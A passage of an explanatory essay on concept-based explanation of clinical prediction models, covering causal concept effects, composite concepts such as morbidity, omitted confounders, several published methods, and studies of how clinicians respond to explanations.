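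A concept like "bicycle" is harder to change in an image than a colour. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a generator, a network that produces images with a chosen concept value, and compared the model's outputs on matched pairs of images. The third column shows these estimates. The generator learns from the same lopsided data, so it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. The team suggests checking that a meaningless dummy concept has almost no effect (it scored 0.003 in their test) and that the label itself has a large one. They warn that passing both checks does not prove an estimate correct.

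An analyst can vary morbidity by editing the columns, without a generator. To vary delirium, the analyst would need a generator, or at least a good account of how a patient's drugs, diagnoses and measurements would have differed without delirium.

### Many ways to raise morbidity

Measuring the causal concept effect requires changing one concept and leaving the rest alone. With a composite concept, it isn't clear what to change. The 70-year-old's morbidity rises from 6 to 7 if the patient is ten years older, has ten more sick days or has one more therapy. Model D, which outputs m², goes from 36 to 49 in each case. Model E stays at 36 in the first two cases and rises to 72 in the third.

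Averaging over the three routes doesn't help much. If they are equally common, the average increase is 13 for model D and 12 for model E, and an analyst who saw only those two numbers would think the models nearly identical. If half of all increases came from therapies, model E's average would rise to 18. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) concludes more generally that the effect of setting an aggregate has no precise meaning until someone specifies how its components change.

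*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) gives the exact condition under which setting an average over geographical zones has a definite effect, assuming each component's effect is linear. If the components can change in any way, the effect is definite only when all of them have the same effect. If every component must shift by the same amount, the effect is always definite, but it is just a weighted average of the separate effects. Applying the second case to patients would require the implausible assumption that age, sick days and therapies all increase by equal amounts as patients become sicker.

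Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared. Berrie, Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs (DAGs)*, point out that countless combinations of weight and height give the same BMI, so an effect of BMI on heart disease doesn't show which of them is responsible. The estimate also depends more on whichever of the two varies more in the sample, and may not hold in another population. Height is fixed by early adulthood but weight can still change, so a later factor such as marital status might affect weight but be affected by height. Adjusting for marital status would then remove confounding from the effect of weight, but also remove part of the real effect of height.

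A trained model is easier to study than heart disease in this respect, because an analyst can set each column directly without worrying about what caused its value. But the result describes only how the model responds to a record. Another therapy might reduce a real patient's sick days next year, so the patient's morbidity might not rise.

### Holding morbidity fixed

The ambiguity is useful, because a model that depends on morbidity as such should be indifferent to it. This suggests a test:

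1. Take records with the same morbidity but different ages, sick days and therapies, and see how much the output varies.
2. Change morbidity by several routes and see how much the output changes.
3. Compare the two.

Nutrition researchers make a similar distinction. Berrie and colleagues distinguish the effect of adding carbohydrate to a diet from the effect of substituting carbohydrate for something else while keeping total energy the same. Step 1 corresponds to the substitution effect.

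| Record | Morbidity | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, 20 sick days, 1 therapy | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| Aged 80, 20 sick days, no therapies | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| Aged 50, 30 sick days, 2 therapies | 6 | 36 | 72 |
| Aged 80, 20 sick days, 1 therapy | 7 | 49 | 36 |
| Aged 70, 30 sick days, 1 therapy | 7 | 49 | 36 |
| Aged 70, 20 sick days, 2 therapies | 7 | 49 | 72 |

Model E's output ranges from 0 to 72 while morbidity stays at 6. Raising morbidity to 7 moves its average only from 36 to 48. The difference between these two levels of morbidity accounts for about 6% of the variance in model E's output, compared with 100% for model D.

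Comparing the two amounts is more practical than requiring no variation in step 1. A model that outputs m² + t fails the strict condition, but at a morbidity of 6 its outputs for these records are 36, 37 and 38, and at 7 they are 50 or 51. A hospital could reasonably say that the model's output depends mainly on morbidity. But the percentage depends on which records the analyst chooses. If all patients with the same morbidity had the same mix of age, sick days and therapies, and those with a morbidity of 7 had more therapies than those with 6, even model E would score 100%. The records therefore have to include unusual mixes.

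### An omitted concept: access to care

Analysts often have only a file of past predictions, so they can study only the patients in it. An omitted concept can then make morbidity look influential. Suppose model E made the predictions, and patients with good access to care receive more therapies. These patients also have more recorded sick days, because employers count only days with a doctor's certificate. The file has no column for access.

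| Access to care | Age | Sick days | Therapies | Morbidity | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 | 20 | 2 | 6 | 72 |
| Good | 70 | 20 | 2 | 7 | 72 |
| Poor | 60 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Poor | 70 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In these four cases, the older of two patients with the same access has higher morbidity but exactly the same output. A linear regression on morbidity alone has a slope of 21.6, which looks like a strong effect. When the analyst adds access, the coefficient of morbidity falls to zero and that of access is 72. The two 60-year-olds may even be equally ill.

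The model doesn't receive access as an input, so standard feature scores can't reveal its role. König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*, offer a way to bring in such a variable after training. They measure how much a model's error grows when one feature is replaced by a random value:

RFI = (error with the replaced feature) − (original error).

The analyst draws the replacement from cases that match on a chosen set of variables, G. When G is empty, this method is the widely used permutation importance. G can also include variables that were unavailable when the model was trained.

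In their simulation, a confounder C influenced two features, x₂ and x₃, as well as the outcome. The features x₁ and x₂ also affected the outcome directly, but x₃ did not. A linear regression trained on 90,000 cases without C learned the formula 1.0x₁ + 1.17x₂ + 0.67x₃. Relative to C, the importance of x₁ stayed the same, that of x₂ fell and that of x₃ vanished. The simulation's equations allow an exact calculation for squared error:

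| Feature | Importance with G empty | Importance relative to C |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| x₂ | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| x₃ | 1.1 | 0 |

The zero for x₃ indicates that x₃ improves predictions only because it carries information about C. The model still uses x₃, with a coefficient of 0.67, so changing x₃ changes its output. If a hospital surveyed its patients about access to care, it could test in the same way whether therapies improve a model's predictions only because they carry information about access.

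Putting morbidity itself into G is not the same as the fixed-morbidity test. Suppose the 70-year-old receives the therapy count of the 50-year-old who also has a morbidity of 6. Age and sick days stay the same, so the new record has two therapies and a morbidity of 7. Model D's output changes from 36 to 49, and therapies would seem to matter beyond morbidity even though Model D uses only morbidity.

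König and colleagues caution that a score of zero is hard to interpret in general, because a poor model can miss a real relationship. Drawing realistic replacements is also difficult when there are many continuous features. They tested the method only on two simulations with linear relationships, so its value for hospital records has yet to be shown.

### Learning causal links from data

Even if nobody knows which concept is missing, patterns in the data may reveal that one is. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) apply an existing algorithm called FCI to a table of concepts and model outputs. FCI repeatedly tests whether two variables are still related among cases that match on other variables, then draws a graph. An arrow from a concept to the output means that the concept is a cause, and a double-headed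 arrow means that an unmeasured factor influences both. A third symbol marks connections whose type can't be determined from the data.

They tried this on 5,000 artificial images containing bars, circles and rectangles. A vertical bar or a circle made a positive label more likely. Rectangles had no effect on the label, but circles and horizontal bars made rectangles more common. A network trained on the pixels was 81% accurate. They then left circles out of the list of concepts to imitate an expert who had forgotten an important one.

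FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause and joined rectangles to the output with a double-headed arrow. It could distinguish the two cases because the images also varied in horizontal bars. If rectangles drove the output, horizontal bars would affect it too, by making rectangles more common. But when vertical bars are held fixed, horizontal bars are unrelated to the output. They become related to it only when the comparison is restricted to images with a rectangle, because a rectangle without a horizontal bar suggests that a circle is present.

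On real data the results were plausible but harder to check. For a network that detects pneumonia, the most stable possible causes of its predictions were collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid around the lungs. The analysis used 239 chest X-rays with seven findings each, and the network was only about 75% accurate. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true causes in this case, and they suggest testing the possible ones by editing X-rays. Their method needs only the model's predictions, which a vendor's customer would have.

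FCI also can't handle variables that determine one another exactly, so an analyst can't put morbidity and all three of its ingredients into one graph. The method is better suited to studying separate conditions, such as delirium and kidney failure, than to testing whether a model uses a sum such as morbidity or the ingredients themselves.

Concepts can also affect each other. If kidney failure sometimes leads to delirium, a measure of kidney failure's effect on predicted risk may or may not include the part that passes through delirium. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) builds a surrogate model that represents such links. An analyst supplies a causal graph of the concepts, drawn by experts or found by an algorithm. The surrogate learns the strength of each arrow while being trained to reproduce the original model's score. To measure a concept's effect on one case, the method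 removes the arrows into that concept, sets the concept to present or absent, and recalculates the score.

Moreira and colleagues state two conditions for a causal reading. The concepts must account fully for the model's behaviour, and the remaining influences on each concept must be independent of one another. Access to care would violate the second condition if it affected several concepts and was missing from the graph.

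| Surrogate | Fidelity, bird photographs | Fidelity, online fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck trained to imitate the model | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| DiConStruct, same arrow strengths for every case | 93.8% | 96.5% |
| DiConStruct, separate strengths for each case | 98.8% | 99.2% |

The version in the last row receives the original model's score as an input, and Moreira and colleagues attribute its advantage to this. The version with fixed strengths performs about as well as a bottleneck without links between concepts. They also reported the graphs with the best fidelity and concept accuracy, but neither measure shows whether the arrows point the right way.

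### Correcting for concepts nobody labelled

*MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) addresses the bias in the access example. If a model's output is a weighted sum of all relevant concepts and some are missing from the data, a regression on the remaining concepts can get their weights wrong. *MCCE* therefore constructs "pseudo-concepts" from the raw input. It takes a network's numerical summary of each input, H, subtracts the part that the observed concepts can predict linearly, and adds what remains to the regression.

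They tested this on restaurant reviews, which have four labelled concepts: food, service, noise and ambiance. People had rewritten reviews to change one concept at a time, so the actual effect on a model was known. Gao and Chen hid one or two of the concepts and measured the average distance between the estimated and actual changes in the model's outputs. For the language model BERT, these were the errors:

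| Method | One concept hidden | Two concepts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the observed concepts | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| MCCE | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| A method trained on the rewritten reviews | 0.98 | 1.01 |

MCCE did almost as well as a method that requires rewritten examples, which is useful because such examples are expensive. But it is doubtful that MCCE works by correcting the weights. Its pseudo-concepts are by construction uncorrelated with the observed concepts, and adding uncorrelated columns to a least-squares regression leaves the other weights unchanged. In the access example, adding the part of access that is unrelated to morbidity would leave morbidity with its misleading coefficient of 21.6.

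The improvement probably comes instead from smaller prediction errors on individual reviews. MCCE estimates an effect by predicting the model's output after the change and subtracting its real output before the change. Any error in the prediction for a review therefore enters the estimate, and the pseudo-concepts reduce this error. A doctor using such a method could get better estimates for single patients and still draw the wrong conclusion about morbidity.

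Gao and Chen validated MCCE on this one dataset because they knew of no other with suitable labels. *LIBERTy* (2026) has since added three more, including one on disease detection. A language model writes each text from an explicit causal model, so changing a concept also changes whatever depends on it. The many explanation methods tested on five models still had substantial room for improvement.

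### The smallest change in concepts that alters a prediction

A doctor may care less about average effects than about what would have changed one patient's prediction. A counterfactual explanation describes such a change. *ConceptCF* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) produces counterfactuals for time series by changing properties such as the trend, the average level or the size of fluctuations. In one example, a model would have classified a movement recording as sitting instead of walking if the fluctuations had been smaller and the average level different.

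The method starts from the most similar training series in another class. It then mixes and alters concepts over up to 100 rounds, keeping the versions that change the prediction with few, small and realistic alterations. On a set of heartbeat recordings called ECG200, it changed an average of 20% of the concepts, or about one of the six. Competing methods changed between 26% and 100% of their units, but some of those units were single time points or short stretches, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. One older method stayed much closer to the original recordings, with a point-by-point distance of 0.068 compared with 0.316 for this method. Jutte and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand these explanations better.

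Like C-SHAP, ConceptCF requires concepts that together can rebuild the original series exactly. Morbidity alone doesn't meet this condition, so a counterfactual that only lowers morbidity is as ambiguous as CLEF's suggestions. For the 70-year-old, a morbidity of 5 could mean an age of 60, which leaves model E's output at 36, or no therapies, which lowers it to 0.

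## The case for explaining models in human concepts

A doctor who learns that lower morbidity could mean either a younger patient or fewer therapies might prefer to hear about age and therapies directly. The general argument for using concepts anyway has five claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People reason in concepts rather than columns | People predict a model's outputs better from concepts than from feature scores |
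| An expert can check concepts against existing knowledge | Experts find more of a model's faults |
| An analyst can choose the question in advance | Tests of concepts fixed beforehand give correct answers, including "no effect" |
| Concepts allow comparison of models with different inputs | One definition, applied to the same patients, gives comparable results for both models |
| Concepts are closer to what a clinician can act on | Clinicians make better decisions |

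### Reasoning in concepts

Kim and colleagues tested how well people understand saliency maps, the image counterpart of feature scores, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on a network's output. They made maps for two of the networks they had trained on captioned photographs, for which they knew whether the picture or the caption mattered more. Fifty online workers studied the maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

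TCAV scores did indicate the right answer for these networks, but none of the workers saw them, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better with concepts. The case for concepts is also weaker for tabular data than for pixels. Nobody reasons about single pixels, but clinicians reason about heart rate every day, so a column for heart rate already records a concept. Concepts are more likely to help with questions about several columns at once. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) reports that clinicians found plots of feature scores confusing and time-consuming when they had to judge how a combination of features contributed to a diagnosis.

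Ramaswamy and colleagues showed concepts to people in an experiment with 125 online workers. The explanations were weighted sums, in which a bed might add 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a sofa might subtract 1.3. Participants marked which concepts they could see in a photograph, and software added up the weights for four possible scenes. The researchers took the highest-scoring scene as the participant's prediction of the network's output. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead.

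| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Concepts had little or no advantage over examples, and examples took less time. The study used only photographs for which marking the concepts correctly would give the network's answer, so every wrong prediction came from a mistake in recognising concepts. Such mistakes matter less for a composite concept in a table, such as morbidity, which software can calculate for the doctor, than for a concept that a clinician has to judge in person, such as delirium.

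When participants could choose between simpler and more accurate explanations, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using fewer than 32. The recognition figures suggest an even lower number, since people missed more concepts with 16 than with 8. By this standard, the intensive-care model's six organ scores are manageable, but the bird model's 112 attributes are too many.

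Experiments with people are expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model instead. It had to predict the outputs of a text classifier, such as one that identifies a person's occupation from their biography. The language model first received a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that mattered for each class. Sometimes it also saw example texts with the classifier's outputs. It then predicted the outputs for new texts, which came without explanations. The accuracy of these predictions was the explanation method's score.

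Explanations made no measurable difference when the classes had their real names, apparently because the reader, GPT-4o-mini, could classify the texts without using the concepts. Explanations clearly helped when the researchers replaced names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Similarly, a doctor who can estimate a patient's risk unaided will often guess a good model's output without understanding the model. A test with doctors would therefore be more informative if it included patients for whom the model's output is surprising.

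The quality of the concepts also mattered. Across 24,560 experimental settings, the best method for finding concepts was non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds activations only by adding parts. Two other standard methods ranked below giving no explanation. Treating each neuron as a concept, without looking for combinations of neurons, still ranked above no explanation, so some of the benefit may not depend on finding good concepts. The rankings were similar with two other language models, but Poché and colleagues stress that there is no proof they would be similar with human readers.

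### Experiments with clinicians

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared how 39 nurses and physicians responded to three kinds of explanation. The model estimated the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Each clinician reviewed five artificial cases, ranked the five most important features, and then saw a set of feature scores, a counterfactual and a rule in random order. After each explanation, they could change their ranking, and they rated their agreement with statements about it from −2 to 2.

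| Average response | Feature scores | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the model" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

(The statements are paraphrases.) Feature scores came first on every measure, although the average ratings were all below 1 ("agree somewhat"). The result suggests that clinicians can use scores for columns, but it doesn't show that they prefer columns to concepts, because all three explanations referred to the same measurements, such as heart rate and oxygen. The clinicians also saw only five to seven of the 55 features at a time, and 30 of the 39 clinicians preferred a short list to a full one.

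An experiment that presented concepts as text would have to separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of the text. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students found a simpler method of scoring features more understandable and trustworthy than SHAP. But when the researchers varied the format separately, the simpler method kept its advantage only when it was presented as text and SHAP as a chart. They concluded that people mainly preferred text. People could likewise prefer a sentence about kidney failure to a chart of laboratory values just because it is a sentence. A fair comparison needs four groups, with data columns and concepts each presented both as text and as a chart.

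Putting feature scores into words may not be enough. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) used templates to turn feature scores and counterfactuals into short arguments. Medical users rated the arguments moderately well, and rated those from feature scores highest, but they were reluctant to use any of them to explain their decisions to colleagues. This is possibly because doctors explain cases to each other in terms of conditions instead of separate measurements, though the arguments may also have been too general for the case at hand.

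The clearest evidence that clinical terms improve decisions comes from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for melanomas and for moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI system that gave detailed explanations in dermatological terms than with one that gave none. The gain is roughly half an image per dermatologist. Feature scores might have helped as much, since the comparison was with an AI that gave no explanations.

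### Checking a model against what experts know

A medical expert can recognise a fault only if it is described in terms that have a medical meaning. The doctor who reviewed the retinopathy network and the clinicians who worked on HACHI found faults through concepts. Testing whether experts find more faults this way than with feature scores would require giving them both kinds of explanation for models with known faults.

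Some clinicians want to check a model's conclusion more than its reasoning. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed the development of a system that estimates infants' risk of cerebral palsy. The clinicians wanted to compare what the system had detected with their own observations of the infant, whereas the developers had assumed they would want technical explanations of its inner workings. Concepts suit this kind of comparison because a doctor can judge separately how ill a patient is and compare that judgment with the calculated morbidity. But agreement between the two is no evidence that the model uses morbidity.

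Existing knowledge can also be wrong or incomplete. If experts reject every concept whose effect surprises them, they will remove some real discoveries along with the faults. They would do better to treat a surprising effect as a reason to investigate the data.

### Questions chosen in advance

Concepts let an analyst start from a suspicion about a model, whereas feature attribution limits the analyst to asking about the columns in the data. Kim and colleagues suspected that two widely used image networks were sensitive to gender and race, although neither was among the networks' labels. They collected examples and found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron". They also confirmed an earlier observation linking ping-pong balls to a particular race.

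An analyst can ask such questions about any concept that someone can define, but the answers need evidence. A TCAV score can be high when the true effect is zero, so the result for aprons is a good reason to run a causal test, but it doesn't measure how much gender affects the output. The analyst also has to fix the concept's definition in advance, because the answer can depend on it.

### Comparing models with different inputs

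Suppose a hospital has to choose between two models that predict death within 30 days. One receives creatinine and urea, and the other receives urine output and drug codes. The models share no input features, so the hospital cannot compare their feature scores directly. It could instead determine the stage of kidney injury for a group of patients and see how each model's predicted risk changes with the stage.

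This requires patients whose records contain the inputs of both models as well as the measurements that define the concept. Both models must also predict the risk of the same outcome. Even then, similar results could have different causes, since the second model might respond to a drug that often accompanies kidney injury rather than to the injury itself. To test this, the hospital would have to change both records in ways that describe the same change in the patient.

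Kim and colleagues partly demonstrate this. They scored concepts such as stripes in two networks whose designs differ too much for their activations to be compared one by one. But both networks received photographs, so the experiment did not test different kinds of input.

### Something a clinician can act on

Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 nurses, physicians and other prescribers about CONCERN, a warning system in use at two American hospitals. It marks each patient green, yellow or red according to the risk of deterioration. One physician wanted to see "the vital signs or the whatever that is making the score change". Many others also wanted to see the specific value responsible. These requests for columns of the data are sensible, because a doctor can treat low blood pressure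 but can't directly treat a higher-level concept such as morbidity.

CONCERN's inputs complicate this evidence. They fall into five groups: the content of nursing notes, how often nurses write them, how often nurses measure vital signs, how often they comment on those measurements, and the administration of drugs. None is the value of a vital sign, so a list of abnormal vital signs would have been an unfaithful explanation, however welcome. The system relies on nurses documenting patients differently when they are worried about them, so its inputs are better understood as indications of a latent concept, the nurses' concern.

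That concept made sense to some of the clinicians. One physician approved of the system because of a lesson from medical training: "trust your nurses, if they're concerned, you're concerned". A doctor who sees a red mark can also act on it by asking the nurse. But frequent documentation doesn't always mean that a nurse is concerned. The same physician remembered a patient who was marked yellow only because other matters required frequent documentation. A nurse doubted that the number of notes could predict anything, because the nurse had always written one per shift whether or not something happened.

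Doctors may not know how to act on scores for columns either. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, physicians who tried a design understood its chart of feature importance but questioned how anyone would act on it. A display could combine concepts and columns by naming kidney failure first and letting the doctor open the creatinine values behind it. Eight of the cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* wanted several explanation types combined in a similar way, though not with concepts. One suggested showing SHAP scores by default and counterfactuals on request. All three studies collected opinions, so they cannot show which display leads to better treatment.

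### Familiar words and poor matches

A concept's name can make an explanation seem clearer than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons in one network twice, using a different collection of photographs each time. Each label was the concept that activated the neuron most. For 60 of the neurons, the two labels were very different. One neuron was labelled "pool table" using the first collection and "horse" using the second. A reader who saw only one label would have had no reason to doubt it.

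Concepts are poor evidence of how a model works if a computer recognises them less reliably than the outcome. Here, the median recognition score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes, where 100% is perfect. For the bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. A correct answer doesn't show that the concepts were right, as *ReCAP* (2026) found for models that diagnose by checking one concept after another.

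The usual reply is that analysts can test whether a concept matches what the model computes, and *ConceptSMILE* (2026) recommends treating concept explanations as claims to be audited. This is a good reply if someone does the tests, but a doctor at the bedside will usually see only the concept's name and not the test results.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose changing the word used for a model's concept. They discuss the "sentiment neuron", so called by its discoverers, whose activation was closely related to whether a text was positive or negative. They would write sentiment with a small M, for "machine", to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has yet found. A hospital could do the same with a direction that a probe has labelled "delirium". The new label would discourage doctors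 from assuming that the model's concept is the same as theirs, although it would not reveal the differences.

### Concepts that nobody thought to ask about

If doctors ask only about morbidity and kidney failure, they may never learn that a model relies on the template of a discharge letter. Methods that search for concepts automatically partly solve this problem. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez let an expert choose among proposed sets of concepts, which helps someone who wants a model that is easy to understand. But this is a poor way to look for faults, because a faulty concept is likely to be one that nobody expected. An auditor may learn more from the sets the expert rejected.

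The analyst can also measure how much of a model's output the chosen concept leaves unexplained. In the earlier comparison of six records, morbidity accounted for about 6% of the variation in model E's output. A doctor can infer from that figure that the output depends mostly on something else, even if nobody has thought to ask about therapies. The figure doesn't identify the missing concept.

### Regularities without a name

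Some of what a model uses may not match any existing human concept. Hewitt and colleagues assume that machines and people categorize the world differently. Their best-known example is move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move surprised experts, and the program won the game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo chose the move because of a general pattern on the board for which players had no concept.

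Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words may be able to cover any concept, but argue that it would be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form "houseboat". They also reject the hope that better models will come to share human concepts. They think a machine that surpasses people is likely to widen the gap between its concepts and human ones, because it can do things that people do not yet know how to do.

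As evidence that people can learn some of these concepts, they cite a study in which researchers extracted unfamiliar patterns from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. This is encouraging, but all four had won world championship titles, and a student can replay a chess position as often as they like. Doctors would have to learn from patients, whose outcomes depend on much more than the pattern being taught.

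Hewitt and colleagues also taught new words to the language model Gemma. For each one, they added the word to Gemma's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent it, so the model behaved exactly as before when the word was absent. One word stood for whatever Gemma itself considered a good answer. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for ones that were extremely "good" in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for the opposite. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma tends to give everything a 4. The method only works on models that accept words as input, so it cannot be used on a model trained on a table of measurements.

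One advantage of tables is that a pattern without a name can still have a formula, such as age times therapies minus sick days. An analyst can test whether a model depends on that formula in the same way as for morbidity. But the doctor would have no medical knowledge to compare the formula with, and would need new evidence from patients to decide whether it is sensible.

### Trust without better decisions

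An explanation that people find clear can make them trust a model too much. *AnyBottle* (2026), which builds concept bottleneck models without human labels, acknowledges that a plausible explanation may do this whether or not it is accurate. Clinicians who used CONCERN tended to trust it more when its colour agreed with their own impression of the patient. A familiar concept that fits their impression could have the same effect, even if the model doesn't use it.

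Many studies measure only trust. According to *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), studies with clinicians typically have fewer than 25 participants and find that explanations generally increase trust and confidence but often require more mental effort. For example, *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* showed 12 cardiologists reports in which a language model had put SHAP scores into words. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. This survey of cardiologists did not test whether they could tell a correct prediction from a wrong one.

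*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which users often followed an AI's suggestions even when they were wrong, unless the interface forced them to stop and think. Clinicians who said they were sceptical sometimes relied on the advice anyway, so how much people say they trust an AI does not reliably predict what they will do.

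The melanoma study partly answers this objection because it measured diagnoses, and they improved. But if the AI was usually right, the dermatologists could have become more accurate by following it more often, without understanding it any better. To tell whether understanding helped, researchers would have to report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions. An explanation that helps people understand the model should make them more likely to accept its correct predictions and to reject its incorrect ones. Brown, Oguss and colleagues could not test this because all five of their cases were realistic high-risk patients whom the model had flagged as high-risk.
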